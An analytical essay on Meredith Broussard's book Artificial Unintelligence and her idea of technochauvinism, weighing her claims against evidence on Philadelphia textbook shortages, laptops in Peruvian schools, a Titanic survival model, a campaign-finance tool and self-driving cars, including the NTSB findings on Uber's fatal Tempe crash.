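# Meredith Broussard's Artificial Unintelligence and the idea of technochauvinism

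## What does the book argue, and what is technochauvinism?

*Artificial Unintelligence: How Computers Misunderstand the World* (MIT Press, 2018) is a book for general readers by Meredith Broussard, an American data journalist and programmer. In it, she explains how computers work and argues against technochauvinism, a word she coined for the belief that technology is always the solution, or always better than the alternatives.

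Broussard came to journalism from the industry she criticises. She told The Verge (2018) that she has been programming since she was 11. In *Investigating AI*, a doctoral thesis about her own books, Broussard (2025) describes studying computer science and English literature, working on AI in the telecom business in the 1990s and leaving for journalism around 2000. Her New York University staff page (NYU, *Meredith Broussard*) lists software jobs at AT&T Bell Labs and the MIT Media Lab and a spell as a features editor at the Philadelphia Inquirer. She is now a professor of journalism at NYU and specialises in data journalism, which means finding stories in numbers and using numbers to tell them.

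The book has three parts. "How Computers Work" covers the basics of machines and programs. "When Computers Don't Work" combines a history of AI with four projects in which Broussard builds or tries out technology. "Working Together" is about collaboration and adds two more projects and a chapter on the future. The projects include a program that tracked textbook shortages in Philadelphia schools, a model that predicts who survived the Titanic, a ride in a driverless car and a tool for reporters who cover campaign money. She presents them as parts of a single argument against technochauvinism.

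### The word

Broussard has defined technochauvinism in slightly different ways. To New Humanist, a British magazine, she called it the assumption that technology is always the solution. In her thesis it is the assumption that technological solutions are superior to other solutions. In *Talking with Meredith Broussard about ‘Artificial Unintelligence’*, an April 2018 interview in the Los Angeles Times, she spoke of a "kind of bias" towards the technological solution and said she had invented a word for it because none existed. The New Humanist definition is a claim that technology will work, while the one in her thesis is a claim that it will work better than the alternatives. A manager could accept the first claim and reject the second, thinking that new software would clear a backlog but that two more clerks would clear it better.

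Broussard's example for the Los Angeles Times was a child learning to read, with a choice between a computer and a board book. Using the computer's mouse takes hand control that children lack until elementary school, and a grasp of left and right. The computer also needs power. A board book needs none of this, and it survives a toddler's drool. The book is therefore the better tool for this child and this task, and anyone who buys the computer on the assumption that newer is better has made the technochauvinist's mistake. The same conclusion may not hold for older children. The example has also aged a little, since a touchscreen removes the need for a mouse. Her general rule, to use the correct tool for the task, still holds, but a judgment against a particular device can become outdated.

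Broussard applies the label fairly carefully. When her interviewer raised Common Core, a set of American school standards, she saw an element of technochauvinism in some of the small decisions but would not call the whole initiative an example. She said One Laptop per Child, a project to equip schoolchildren with cheap laptops, was "definitely" one. Its planners, she said, provided a hand crank because children's homes lacked electricity, but did not send lesson plans in local languages or provide enough technical support because they assumed that everybody would take a laptop and figure it out.

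### From calculation to society

Broussard starts from the premise that a computer is a machine that calculates, so it can do anything that somebody manages to turn into mathematics. Computer vision works because programmers represent an image as a grid of pixels and then transform the numbers. A voice assistant can answer a question about the weather even though its builders used no knowledge of meteorology, because they can use millions of recorded questions to link a sequence of sounds to a program that fetches the temperature. Broussard admires these achievements, but stresses that the system analyses the data mathematically, without dealing with its content.

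Her next premise is that not everything can become mathematics. According to Heath's (2021) review *Meredith Broussard, Artificial Unintelligence*, in the *International Journal of Communication*, the book argues that computers suit straightforward quantitative analysis but do badly on social issues and on problems that call for adaptability. Her argument relies heavily on this premise, which conflates two different obstacles. Computers only calculate, but what they can do depends on which tasks people find a way to express mathematically, and Broussard herself told New Humanist that smart people have kept finding more such tasks. Few people in 2018 would have expected writing fluent prose to be one of them. By 2025, she was explaining how a language model picks one probable word after another. She granted that "it's impressive that this process works", though she found the results mediocre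 and often untrue.

Broussard's premise holds up much better for other tasks, which are difficult for a reason that has little to do with computers. A city cannot calculate the fairest way to divide money among its schools until people agree on what fairness requires, and a faster computer does not help them agree.

Broussard also argues that data are "socially constructed", because people decide what to count and then count it. Altschuler (2018), in the newspaper review *Meredith Broussard’s ‘Artificial Unintelligence’*, considered this principle the most valuable thing in the book. One of her examples is a kindergarten class that adds up the pockets in the classroom every week. The children are still learning to count, so the total is always a bit off, and she thinks every dataset resembles theirs to some degree. Makers leave their oversights in programs and devices too. Broussard told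 New Humanist about a soap dispenser whose sensor responded to light skin, and to a white paper towel, but not to dark skin. She said this happened because nobody on the team had bothered to check.

People also have to keep a system running. In a small example, Broussard complained to The Verge about a summer camp that required parents to upload a scan of a child's immunisation record and then type in every dose with its date. She reckoned this would take three or four times as long as posting a photocopy. Larger systems need paid staff to look after the details and fix what breaks, which often costs far more than expected. If nobody does that work, users go back to whatever is easier.

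Computation suits well-defined tasks, but it often fails on social ones, where the data are partial, people disagree about the aim, and the upkeep never ends. Broussard says that people who rely exclusively on computation for complex social questions are relying on "artificial unintelligence", the phrase in her title. She does not argue that computers have no part in such questions, and she used one to investigate the Philadelphia schools.

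### Two things called AI

Broussard thinks the name "artificial intelligence" encourages people to expect too much. In the book's introduction, she separates general AI from narrow AI, a contrast she calls "the difference between dreams and reality". General AI is "the Hollywood version", such as a robot butler or a machine that might become sentient and take over the government. Narrow AI is mathematics used to predict something or perform a specific task, and it is the only kind anyone has built. Machine learning, in which programmers fit a mathematical model to examples so that it can make predictions about new cases, is narrow AI.

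Because "AI" refers to both real statistical tools and fictional machines like the Terminator, somebody who hears that a court or a bank "uses AI" can confuse the two without noticing. The term "machine learning" adds to the confusion. Programmers use it for a procedure, but to most other people it suggests a mind that learns as a child does, and Broussard admits that even to her it still suggests a sentient being in the computer. Crediting the statistical tool with the powers of the fictional one is the magical thinking she complains of.

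Broussard's distinction between general and narrow AI is a sound warning about words, but it describes the field only roughly. She writes that computer scientists gave up on general AI in the 1990s and that it is now called Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence, but that label usually refers to an older style of program in which people wrote out rules for handling symbols. Her general AI also combines wide ability with sentience and a humanlike mind. Researchers who speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI) mostly mean only the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do, whether or not the system feels anything. A program could come a long way towards AGI in that sense and still be purely mathematical in hers. The general-purpose chatbots that came after the book fit poorly into either of her two categories.

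### Where the belief came from

Broussard traces technochauvinism to particular people, and her history centres on Marvin Minsky, the MIT scientist often called the father of artificial intelligence. She told The Verge that mainstream beliefs about technology owe much to the utopian visions of a very small, homogeneous group of people like him. The politics came from the 1960s counterculture, when people who had tried and failed to make new worlds in communes carried the same ideology into cyberspace, where they hoped to live beyond government. She writes that this is why the internet has no national territories. Technolibertarianism grew out of this ideology, and she regards it as the default politics of Silicon Valley and blames it for the industry's aversion to regulation.

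Broussard argues that two habits sustain technochauvinism. The first is a cult of genius. As Heath reports the argument, people in the field expect an expert in one area to be an expert in everything, and they prize brilliance over hard work and social skill, which keeps the field white and male and drives other people out. The second is "positive asymmetry", in which technologists share supportive comments and shun critics, so designers can easily ignore the trouble a product might cause. Broussard confirmed to the Los Angeles Times that "chauvinism" has a gendered sense, and she pointed to Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor whose own name led her to notice and show that searches for black-sounding names brought up advertisements for things like bail bonds.

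This history accounts well for the industry's rhetoric. But it cannot show that the belief is false, since a true belief can have odd origins, and it does little to explain why an insurer or a school board buys software. Broussard partly concedes the second point. She told The Verge that executives are not really thinking about a separate utopian world when they make decisions about technology.

### Solutionism and Thierer's objections

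She also uses that concession to distinguish technochauvinism from technological utopianism, the expectation that machines will bring about a better world. The camp organiser who replaces a paper form with a website may well assume that digital is better without being a utopian.

Technological solutionism is a closer relative of technochauvinism. The term comes from the critic Evgeny Morozov, and *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018) defines it as the belief that "all difficulties have benign (usually technological) solutions". Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, treats solutionism and technochauvinism as separate parts of one larger outlook. Solutionism reduces a complex issue to a problem with a single fix, and technochauvinism then justifies choosing a technological fix by claiming that it is inherently superior. Either can occur without the other. *The Contestation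 of Tech Ethics* (2021) describes an "ethical solutionism", in which people promote principles and codes of ethics, rather than more technology, as the cure for the harms of technology. The summer-camp form of technochauvinism involves choosing a worse tool over a better one but no complex social problem, so Morozov's term hardly applies to it.

Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy writer, thought that the new word added nothing. In September 2018, on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog hostile to internet regulation, he responded to a *Wall Street Journal* article that quoted another of Broussard's definitions, that technology is "always the highest and best solution" and superior to "the people-based solution". Thierer called this a nonsensical dichotomy. He argued that technology is the application of knowledge to a task, and people do the applying, so every technological solution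 is a people-based one. He also said the complaint was not new, since Siva Vaidhyanathan had already written of techno-fundamentalism and Morozov of solutionism. Thierer considered all these terms variants of technological determinism, the idea that technology advances regardless of what society does. He saw in much criticism of this kind nostalgia for a past when people were in reality hungry and dirty and died young.

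Thierer's criticism of the wording in the *Journal* is right, since a board book and a paper form are both technology by his definition. But in her introduction, Broussard describes technochauvinists as so attached to computing that they use it even where it is the wrong tool. On that reading, she is comparing computation with the alternatives, including older tools and paid staff. That comparison makes sense, though "computer chauvinism" would have been a more exact name.

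The charge that technochauvinism repackages older ideas is partly right, since many writers had made the general complaint before 2018. But determinism is the belief that technology drives social change, while technochauvinism is the belief that technological solutions are better than others. A person can believe that technology drives history and still hate where it is going. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* likewise treats determinism and solutionism as closely intertwined but not identical.

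The charge of nostalgia fits Broussard worst. She told the Los Angeles Times that she is "pro-technology", in schools as elsewhere, and she praised an initiative to bring computer science to all pupils. She objects to using technology as a replacement, and called portable devices in classrooms "an add-on, not a substitute". When The Verge asked for the opposite of technochauvinism, she answered "Realism", which for her included using technology to make sure that every school has enough books, pencils and electrical sockets. Some of her other remarks do give Thierer's criticism some support. She told New Humanist that many important things in the United States had become far worse since the internet age began, and listed income inequality and a resurgence of racism without showing that the internet had caused either. "An add-on, not a substitute" would also make a poor rule outside the classroom,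 because some replacements are plain improvements, as when computers replaced typewriters.

### A creed or a habit?

Thierer granted that some evangelists go too far and suggest that innovation can solve all the world's problems, but it is unclear whether anybody holds the belief in Broussard's literal terms. A single counterexample, such as a board book, refutes the claim that technology is always the better choice. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes about as close as anyone in print, with a manifesto that denies there is any "material problem" that more technology cannot solve. But he is claiming that technology is sufficient, not that it is always the better choice, and the word "material" excludes many problems. Pérez-Urbina analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025 and found a broad range of stances, more polarised after the launch of ChatGPT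 and on the whole more favourable to technological supremacy. Pérez-Urbina does not claim that adherents always hold the doctrine consciously.

Broussard's wording mostly suggests that technochauvinism is a habit. She calls it a bias and an assumption, and acknowledges that "smart and well-intentioned people" fall into it. In her thesis, she counts 375 scholarly publications that use the term and again describes it as a kind of pro-technology bias. In this sense, it is a tendency to turn to software first and require less evidence for it than for the alternatives. Even people who would reject the slogan could easily have this tendency.

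It is also harder to prove. A failed computer project is not enough evidence, because paper schemes also fail, often for the same reasons. The planners of One Laptop per Child neglected lesson plans and support staff, which might show a bias towards technology or just bad planning. To tell which, one would want to know whether they had worked out what the same money would buy in books and teachers, and whether their funders would have accepted a scheme without laptops on equally weak evidence. Broussard's Los Angeles Times account of the project includes neither comparison.

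## What do its school and machine-learning projects show?

Broussard studied the Philadelphia public schools' failed computer system for textbook inventory far more closely than she did One Laptop per Child. Her son attended one of the schools. Broussard (2014) told the story in The Atlantic four years before it became a chapter of the book.

Broussard's school project began with a first-grade worksheet that asked her son to name natural resources. She suggested oil, gas and coal, but he rejected them because they were not on the list his teacher had given in class. He would start taking Pennsylvania's standardised tests in third grade, and Broussard, who had taught an SAT preparation course, looked for a way to game them. She and a team of professional developers wrote software to analyse the available data, and she visited schools and talked to teachers. After six months she concluded that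 a pupil could game the test by reading the textbook that contained the answers.

In one of her examples, the 2009 test asked third-graders to write a three-digit even number and explain how they arrived at it. One sample answer was correct but earned only one point out of two, because the explanation lacked the reasoning the markers wanted. *Everyday Math*, the McGraw-Hill course that most Philadelphia elementary schools used, drills pupils in that reasoning. Broussard argues that a child without the book can learn what an even number is but will find it hard to guess how the test-maker wants it explained.

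Broussard attributes the match between tests and textbooks to business, since the three companies that dominate American school testing also publish textbooks. Her evidence is weaker for Pennsylvania than for the country as a whole. The company that marked the state's tests was McGraw-Hill's partner on a separate federal contract, which is a looser tie than one company writing both the tests and the textbooks.

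Broussard then tried to find out which schools had the books. The district could not tell her which curriculum each school followed, but its policy required every school to enter its books in a central database. She worked out the curricula from the titles and wrote a program to check whether each school had as many books as pupils. The average school had 27 percent of the books it needed, and at least ten schools had none, according to their own records. She estimated that buying the missing books would cost $68 million.

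At Tilden Middle School, the inventory showed 42 copies of the eighth-grade reading textbook for 117 pupils in 2012–13. Each copy cost $114.75. The district allowed the school $30.30 per pupil for books in all subjects combined, or about $3,545 for the whole eighth grade. The Philadelphia Citizen's *The Mystery of the Missing Textbooks* gives the cost of the 75 missing copies as $8,606.25, which is more than twice the grade's allowance for the year. The following year the district cut the book budget to zero.

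The inventory was also wrong. At the Academy at Palumbo, a magnet school, it listed zero copies of a calculus book, but Broussard and a maths teacher found a box of 24 new copies in a locked office. The calculus teacher was using a different book, which a friend had helped her get from a school that had closed. That book did not appear on Broussard's printout.

Broussard calls this a data problem that is "actually a people problem". Somebody has to count the books and type in the numbers, and state cuts had left fewer assistants to do it. The official in charge of supplies, doing a job that had once occupied a whole staff, relied on a checklist where each principal ticked a box to confirm that the school had enough books.

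It is less clear that this was technochauvinism. The district's superintendent ordered the database after a student said "I don't have a book" at a public meeting in 2009, and answering that complaint with software does fit the term. But budget cuts removed the staff, and without them a card index would have gone out of date just as fast.

### Would more books have raised the scores?

A neglected database is a weak basis for the 27 percent figure. The district's spokesman told The Philadelphia Citizen that the district did not use the system and that most principals sent in typed lists instead. Some of the schools that recorded no books may have had plenty but nobody to enter them. Broussard conceded that her $68 million figure could be too high, though she thought it was more likely much too low. She gave no reason for this, and the box at Palumbo suggests the opposite. Still, many schools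 were almost certainly short of books, since the budget was zero and teachers were scavenging from schools that had closed.

The link to test scores is much weaker. Tilden's eighth-graders averaged 29.4 percent in reading, against 57.9 percent across the district, and Broussard presents those scores alongside the school's missing reading textbooks. But schools that are short of books are usually short of other things too. Across the district, 79 percent of pupils qualified for free or cheaper lunches, and many moved from school to school; one teacher said she had gained or lost a student at least every two weeks. Broussard's article does not compare equally poor schools with different supplies of books, or the same schools before and after a delivery, so it cannot isolate the effect of books.

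Broussard's own claims about textbooks vary in strength. In *Artificial intelligence tool for reporters*, a summary of her research for journalists, Broussard (2014) wrote that students without textbooks "can't achieve passing scores", a claim that one child passing without a textbook would disprove. In the introduction to *Artificial Unintelligence*, she calls a book in the hands of a child a "cheap, effective solution that works well", although she estimated that Philadelphia needed $68 million worth of them. She was more careful with The Philadelphia Citizen, which reports her view that the right textbooks would not magically raise scores, since pupils would still need paper, pencils, copiers and lunch. The Public Interest Law Center's *Article in The Atlantic on Standarized Testing and Education Inequality* favors the stronger version, crediting her with revealing the "massive impact"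 of access to materials on a student's ability to succeed.

I think only the claim about fairness holds up. A state should not judge pupils and teachers by a test without supplying the material the test covers, even if the books raised scores by only a few points.

Karin Chenoweth, who responded to the article in HuffPost, agreed that the tests measure specific knowledge and pointed out that the educator E. D. Hirsch had built a career on the same insight. Hirsch found that black students at a Richmond community college could match University of Virginia students on passages about everyday subjects, such as sharing a room or driving in traffic, but could not follow one about Lee's surrender to Grant because nobody had taught them the background they needed. On this account, pupils need to be taught a coherent body of material, and a publisher's textbook is only one way to deliver it. Chenoweth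 also blamed incoherent management, which leaves unused books in some schools and too few in others. The calculus books in the locked office are an example of this problem, and more money would not have made them available to students.

Broussard responded to the broken database by building a website, Stacked Up, where anyone could see which books a school had, which it needed and what they would cost. She also worked out how volunteers could count the books with a $1.99 barcode-scanning app. District officials showed little interest, and their spokesman said that a principal might need paper more than books.

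### Laptops in rural Peru

Researchers have tested One Laptop per Child with a control group, which the Philadelphia study lacks. Peru received about 902,000 of the laptops, the project's largest deployment, and a lottery among poor rural schools determined which ones got them.

Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied 318 schools after 15 months. The programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used them much more at school and at home, but the researchers found no effect on maths or language scores. An earlier version of the paper (2012) also reports some gains in general cognitive skills.

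*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) tracked a separate group of 531 schools over ten years to see whether schools just needed more time to learn how to use the machines. It found no significant effect on academic performance, on the completion of primary or secondary school, or on university enrolment. There was some evidence that pupils in the laptop schools moved up through the grades more slowly. The children became better at using computers, but their cognitive skills did not improve.

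In a working-paper version, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024) estimated the effects precisely enough to rule out average gains among second-graders of more than 0.05 standard deviations in maths and 0.03 in reading, both very small. Some control schools later got laptops, which would shrink any measured difference, but they never had close to one per child.

So Broussard was right that the project failed to raise attainment, at least in Peru, but her explanation holds up only in part. She told the Los Angeles Times that pupils ended up using the laptops to watch films, television and porn, which fits poorly with schools where the laptops had no internet access. Peru also chose schools with electricity or gave them solar panels, and it planned a 40-hour course for the teachers. Teachers in the programme were more likely to report some training, but they were no better with the laptops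 than other teachers and used computers in class only a little more. This supports her complaint that teachers were left without enough help, and suggests that they need something other than a short course.

The trial compared laptops with no laptops, so it cannot show that books would have done better. The machines cost about $200 each, when Peru was spending around $461 a year on each primary pupil, and nobody tested what the same money would have achieved in textbooks or teachers' pay. Each laptop came with about 200 e-books, yet reading scores did not rise. Although these were not textbooks matched to a test, the result is a reason not to assume that access to reading material is enough.

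The trial also does not show that technology in schools fails generally. Cueto and colleagues cite research on Peruvian schools that gained internet access, where second-grade scores rose slightly in the first year and by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations after five years. That study was not randomised, but it used the same national exams.

### Predicting who survived the Titanic

In the machine-learning chapter, Broussard builds a model to predict which passengers survived the Titanic, a standard exercise for beginners. Her thesis lists the steps in a chapter summary that she generated with Google's NotebookLM.

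Broussard starts with a table in which each row is a passenger and the columns give details such as class, sex, age, fare and survival. Some entries are missing, so she has to decide how to fill them. A common choice for a missing age is the median, which gives a real person an invented age. She converts words such as "male" and "female" into numbers and picks the columns, or features, that seem likely to matter. She also divides the passengers into a training set, which the computer uses to fit the model, and a test set.

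The model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. The algorithm picks the question that best separates the survivors from the dead in the training data, perhaps whether the passenger was male. It then picks the best next question within each group, and so on. To predict the fate of a new passenger, say a man of 22 in third class with a cheap ticket, the program follows the answers down the tree and reports what happened to most of the training passengers who ended up in the same place.

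Broussard's model was 97 percent accurate, according to the World Economic Forum's *How probing the Titanic sinking demonstrates the shortcomings of AI*. The article does not specify whether that was on the training set or on passengers the model had not seen. A decision tree with no limit on its size can keep splitting the training passengers by age and fare until nearly every one has a separate branch. It has then more or less memorised the list, and will get those passengers wrong mainly where two have identical details but different fates. *The Titanic dataset has a twist*, a tutorial on the same data, gives an accuracy of about 81.5 percent for a more sophisticated model under cross-validation, in which the programmer repeatedly holds back some of the passengers and tests the model on them. Broussard's 97 percent is therefore almost certainly a score on the training data, and a poor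 guide to how well her model predicts the fates of other passengers.

The model also ranked fare as the most important factor in survival. I would not rely on that ranking either. A tree can split a column with many values, like fare, in far more ways than a column with two, like sex, and this tends to inflate the importance score of the column with more values.

None of this undermines Broussard's main point, which is about what people do with such a model. An insurer could use it to justify charging first-class passengers less for travel insurance, and she calls that absurd because it penalises people for not being rich enough to travel first class. One objection to such pricing is that the pattern comes from one ship on one night and reflects who could reach the lifeboats and whom the officers let in, so it may be useless for pricing the next voyage. Better data would resolve that objection,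 but not a second one. If the pattern did hold on other ships, an accurate price would make third-class passengers pay extra because shipping companies looked after them badly.

Her other arguments in the chapter are weaker. She writes that no statistical prediction can ever be 100 percent accurate, because human beings are not statistics, and describes two passengers whose fates depended on how far they jumped from the Titanic. But an insurer doesn't need to know who will jump far enough, only roughly how many claims to expect. She also writes that if pricing algorithms reflect the world as it is, then women, poor people and minorities "inevitably get charged more". She has real examples, such as more expensive haircuts and razors for women, but her own model is a counterexample, because women survived the sinking at a much higher rate than men and an insurer using the model would charge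 them less.

### Human games and popular answers

Programmers can generate as much data as they want from a game, whereas the data on the Titanic is limited to what survives. When Broussard was writing, the most celebrated machine-learning system was AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, which had beaten professional players of the board game Go. She treats it as narrow AI, good at one game, and stresses that its makers had trained it on records of games between human players, so its play drew on a good deal of human skill.

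In October 2017, a few months before the book came out, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. The program started with only the rules of Go, learned by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This showed that human games had been a convenient source of training data but not a necessary one. But the method depends on exact rules and an undisputed winner, which let the program generate and score its own examples. A school district can't generate an inventory of its books this way, so someone still has to count them.

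Often there is no agreed winner, and Broussard argues that programmers then tend to substitute popularity for quality. A computer cannot easily measure whether an article is good, but it can count clicks. She told The Verge that plenty of things online are popular but not good, "like racism or ramen burgers", and that a system with no filter for quality will give people better access to extremist content. When the Los Angeles Times asked her about Facebook, she pointed out that ranking by popularity also invites cheating. Popularity is still some evidence of quality when people can judge what they are getting and are not just copying one another, but it is much weaker evidence when the ranking determines what they see.

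In her thesis, Broussard extends the complaint to language models. NotebookLM described kindergarteners who count pockets as collecting pocket money. She found on Google Trends that "pocket money" was a far more common search than "pocket data", and concluded that such models choose words that are "popular, not good". That is a plausible explanation of this mistake, but it is one error by an October 2024 product. Developers also train these models on people's judgments of which answers are better, so the models do not always produce the most common phrase.

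### Software for reporters

Broussard sees more journalism as part of the remedy for bad computational decisions. Algorithmic accountability reporting investigates how decision-making software works and whom it affects. Her examples include ProPublica's work on COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. ProPublica found bias against black defendants. When Broussard investigates other people's software, she reads the documentation, tries to reconstruct how the system works and checks her conclusions in interviews. She told the Los Angeles Times that a high-level computational investigation takes ten times as long as an ordinary one and can cost more than a million dollars.

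She has also tried to make investigations cheaper. The software behind the Philadelphia story adapts the expert system, an older kind of AI in which programmers write down a specialist's knowledge as rules. Broussard's rules describe what should be true under law or policy, for instance that every pupil has a book. The program compares these rules with the data and displays the mismatches, and a reporter decides which are worth pursuing.

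Bailiwick, the campaign-finance tool in the book's next-to-last chapter, applies the same design to American elections. Broussard asked leading campaign-finance reporters which stories they wrote most often, then joined several sets of official data to make the material for those stories easy to see. She told her NYU colleague Joshua Tucker that the tool covered more than 4,000 federal candidates and 17,000 political committees (Tucker 2016, *Here's a new tool that allows journalists to quickly and easy visualize*). She had noticed that Donald Trump's campaign had spent $1.9 million on hats, and hoped somebody would write about it. An editor who heard her speak at Stanford looked up the site and assigned a story on the candidates' travel spending. The story reported that Trump's campaign had paid more than $5.9 million to his own private jet service.

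Broussard says that use by editors and journalists showed that Bailiwick was effective. One published story and a class of 25 students are modest evidence for that, and they do not show that reporters would have missed the jet payments without it. The tool did suit its task, since the records were public and already digital, and the reporters knew what they were looking for. But it needed constant upkeep, taking in new filings every night and reloading all its data every week, and NYU paid the running costs. Broussard shut it down in mid-2017, when the Federal Election Commission changed the format of its data feed.

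## Was the book right about self-driving cars?

Bailiwick left every judgement to a reporter, whereas the builders of driverless cars want to remove the human driver. Broussard thought they were a long way from doing so.

Broussard first rode in a self-driving car in 2007, and told New Humanist that she thought she "was going to vomit, or die, or both". The car was almost certainly Little Ben, a Toyota Prius that a University of Pennsylvania team had converted for a race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Broussard reported on a practice session that year for The Pennsylvania Gazette, though she did not explicitly say that she was aboard. In an empty parking lot, the car lurched left and right and headed for a light pole. Its lasers were scanning the area ahead, but the software had not registered the pole as an obstacle. On a later attempt, the car headed for a parked snowplow.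 After more coding, it drove smoothly around an oval course, which Broussard compared to a carnival ride without a track.

Broussard concludes in the book that "the cyborg future is not coming any time soon". Little Ben did better than her ride suggested. That November it completed DARPA's 60-mile course of moving obstacles and merging traffic, which only six of the original 89 entrants managed, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *“Little Ben” Finishes Fourth*. One bad ride was weak evidence about the technology even in 2007. By 2018 Broussard had more specific objections, which she set out in the book and in an Atlantic article that March, republished by Nextgov as *Self-Driving Cars Still Don't Know How to See*.

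### How such a car drives

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described in detail how Uber's test cars from that period worked in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Staff first drove each route manually while the sensors recorded it, which produced a map of the road markings, curbs, signals, signs and buildings. On later trips, a lidar on the roof measured distances by sending out pulses of laser light and timing their reflections. Eight radars did much the same with radio waves, and eleven cameras monitored the surroundings and read signs and traffic lights.

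The software compared these readings with the map to locate the car. It classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and predicted the object's path from its class and its recent movement. If that path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or steering.

Broussard's description in The Atlantic is similar but gives GPS a much larger role. She compares the car's view to a 1980s driving game and says the car moves through a grid of coordinates by satellite while cameras keep it between the painted lines. Several of her objections depend on this description.

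### The technical objections

Broussard wrote that autonomous cars cannot operate where the lane markings have worn away, as on many streets in New York. That was a reasonable criticism of features that steer by painted lines alone, but too sweeping for a car with a detailed map, which can also locate itself by curbs and buildings. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has since driven hundreds of millions of miles, mostly on city streets, some of which must have had worn markings. But a map goes out of date when the road changes, and temporary lane closures have caused some of Waymo's worst problems.

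Broussard's warning about GPS was mistaken in 2018, at least for Uber's design. She told New Humanist that if a truck with a cheap GPS jammer pulled up beside a driverless taxi at high speed, the taxi "is going to crash, with your kid inside". The NTSB found that Uber's car used GPS to establish its position when the operator switched the system on. After that, it checked its position mainly by lidar. Little Ben did depend heavily on GPS, and after it nearly hit the light pole, one of its engineers joked that they were "only a GPS reading away from death". Broussard may have been generalising from that generation of cars.

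Broussard's claims about the weather hold up better. Lidar beams bounce off snow, rain and dust, and Uber did not allow testing in heavy rain or snow, though it allowed testing on wet roads. The ban on "other bad weather" was already loosening by 2018, when Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* reported that the cars in the state's first driverless permit could handle fog. The safety record still leaves open how well the cars handle snow, because the cities in Waymo's published comparison get hardly any. Flooding has also caused problems, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) mentions a flood-related recall earlier that year.

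Broussard also warned that a sparkly unicorn sticker on a stop sign could defeat image recognition. Laboratory tests had shown that small changes to a picture could fool the neural networks that classify images. But Broussard noted that engineers can also program a car to stop at a particular place on its map, which would help with a defaced sign but not with a temporary one. Waymo's 2026 recalls concerned floods, closed lanes and officers directing traffic rather than stickers. Its cars have also had trouble with signals that nobody had altered. Federal regulators are asking why they kept passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights, mostly after the company said it had fixed the fault, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

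Her next example was a parked fire truck that suddenly pulls out. She wrote that, to save computing power, the cars predict paths only for objects that already seem to be moving, so they react too late. This was partly true of Uber's software, which predicted that any object it could not identify would stay where it was. But if it classified an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it predicted that the object would travel along that lane. Prediction can still fail when a vehicle moves in an unusual way. *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024) describes a Waymo car that hit a pickup truck being towed backwards at an angle, because the car's software wrongly predicted how the truck would move.

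Broussard's broader claim that autonomous cars "can't react quickly" has not held up well. Waymo reports that its cars have had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and estimates that human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance.

Broussard's oddest objection is about power. In *The trolley problem*, an excerpt from the book, Broussard (2019) says that the two onboard servers generate about 5,000 watts, enough to heat a 400-square-foot room, and that nobody had worked out how to cool them. The load was a real engineering problem. Little Ben's team chose a hybrid partly because its big battery could run the computers, and Uber removed a row of seats to fit its equipment. Waymo has since driven 92 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, one of the hottest cities in the United States, so cooling has not proved an obstacle. The computers may still reduce how far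 a car can travel on a charge.

### The crash in Tempe

Broussard wrote the Atlantic article days after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She called such a death inevitable and took it as evidence that the cars did not work as well as their makers wanted people to believe. The NTSB's reconstruction supports her view of this car, in some ways more strongly than she could have known when she wrote.

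Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was plenty of time. But Uber's designers had not accounted for jaywalkers, and the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each switch, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

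The car's software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and it did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, Arizona's lax supervision of testing, and Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs.

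Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its braking avoided the collision in 17. In the other three, it cut the speed at impact to under 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the braking would probably have been somewhat less effective in reality.

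Broussard raised the possibility that the car had followed a programmed decision to save its occupants and kill a bystander, though she said it was too soon to tell. The NTSB found no such decision. The idea comes from the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In the book, Broussard imagines a Mercedes skidding towards children at a bus stop and hitting them rather than a tree, because its makers chose to protect the driver. She had some basis for this, since a Mercedes safety manager had told *Car and Driver* that the car should "save the one in the car". But software can make that choice only if it has identified the children, determined that the car cannot stop and found another path, and Uber's software never identified Herzberg as a person.

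Broussard's Mercedes example is weak, but her underlying question, about who makes these decisions on everyone else's behalf, still matters. She complains that engineers often fail to think through "the implications of small design decisions", and Uber's one-second delay illustrates this better than the Mercedes does. The delay was an ethical choice, even if it looked like an engineering detail, because it avoided unnecessary violent manoeuvres but increased the risk to anyone who really was in front of the car. Waymo reports seven injury crashes involving pedestrians, against an estimated 93 for human drivers, so the Uber case does not show that driverless cars in general sacrifice bystanders.

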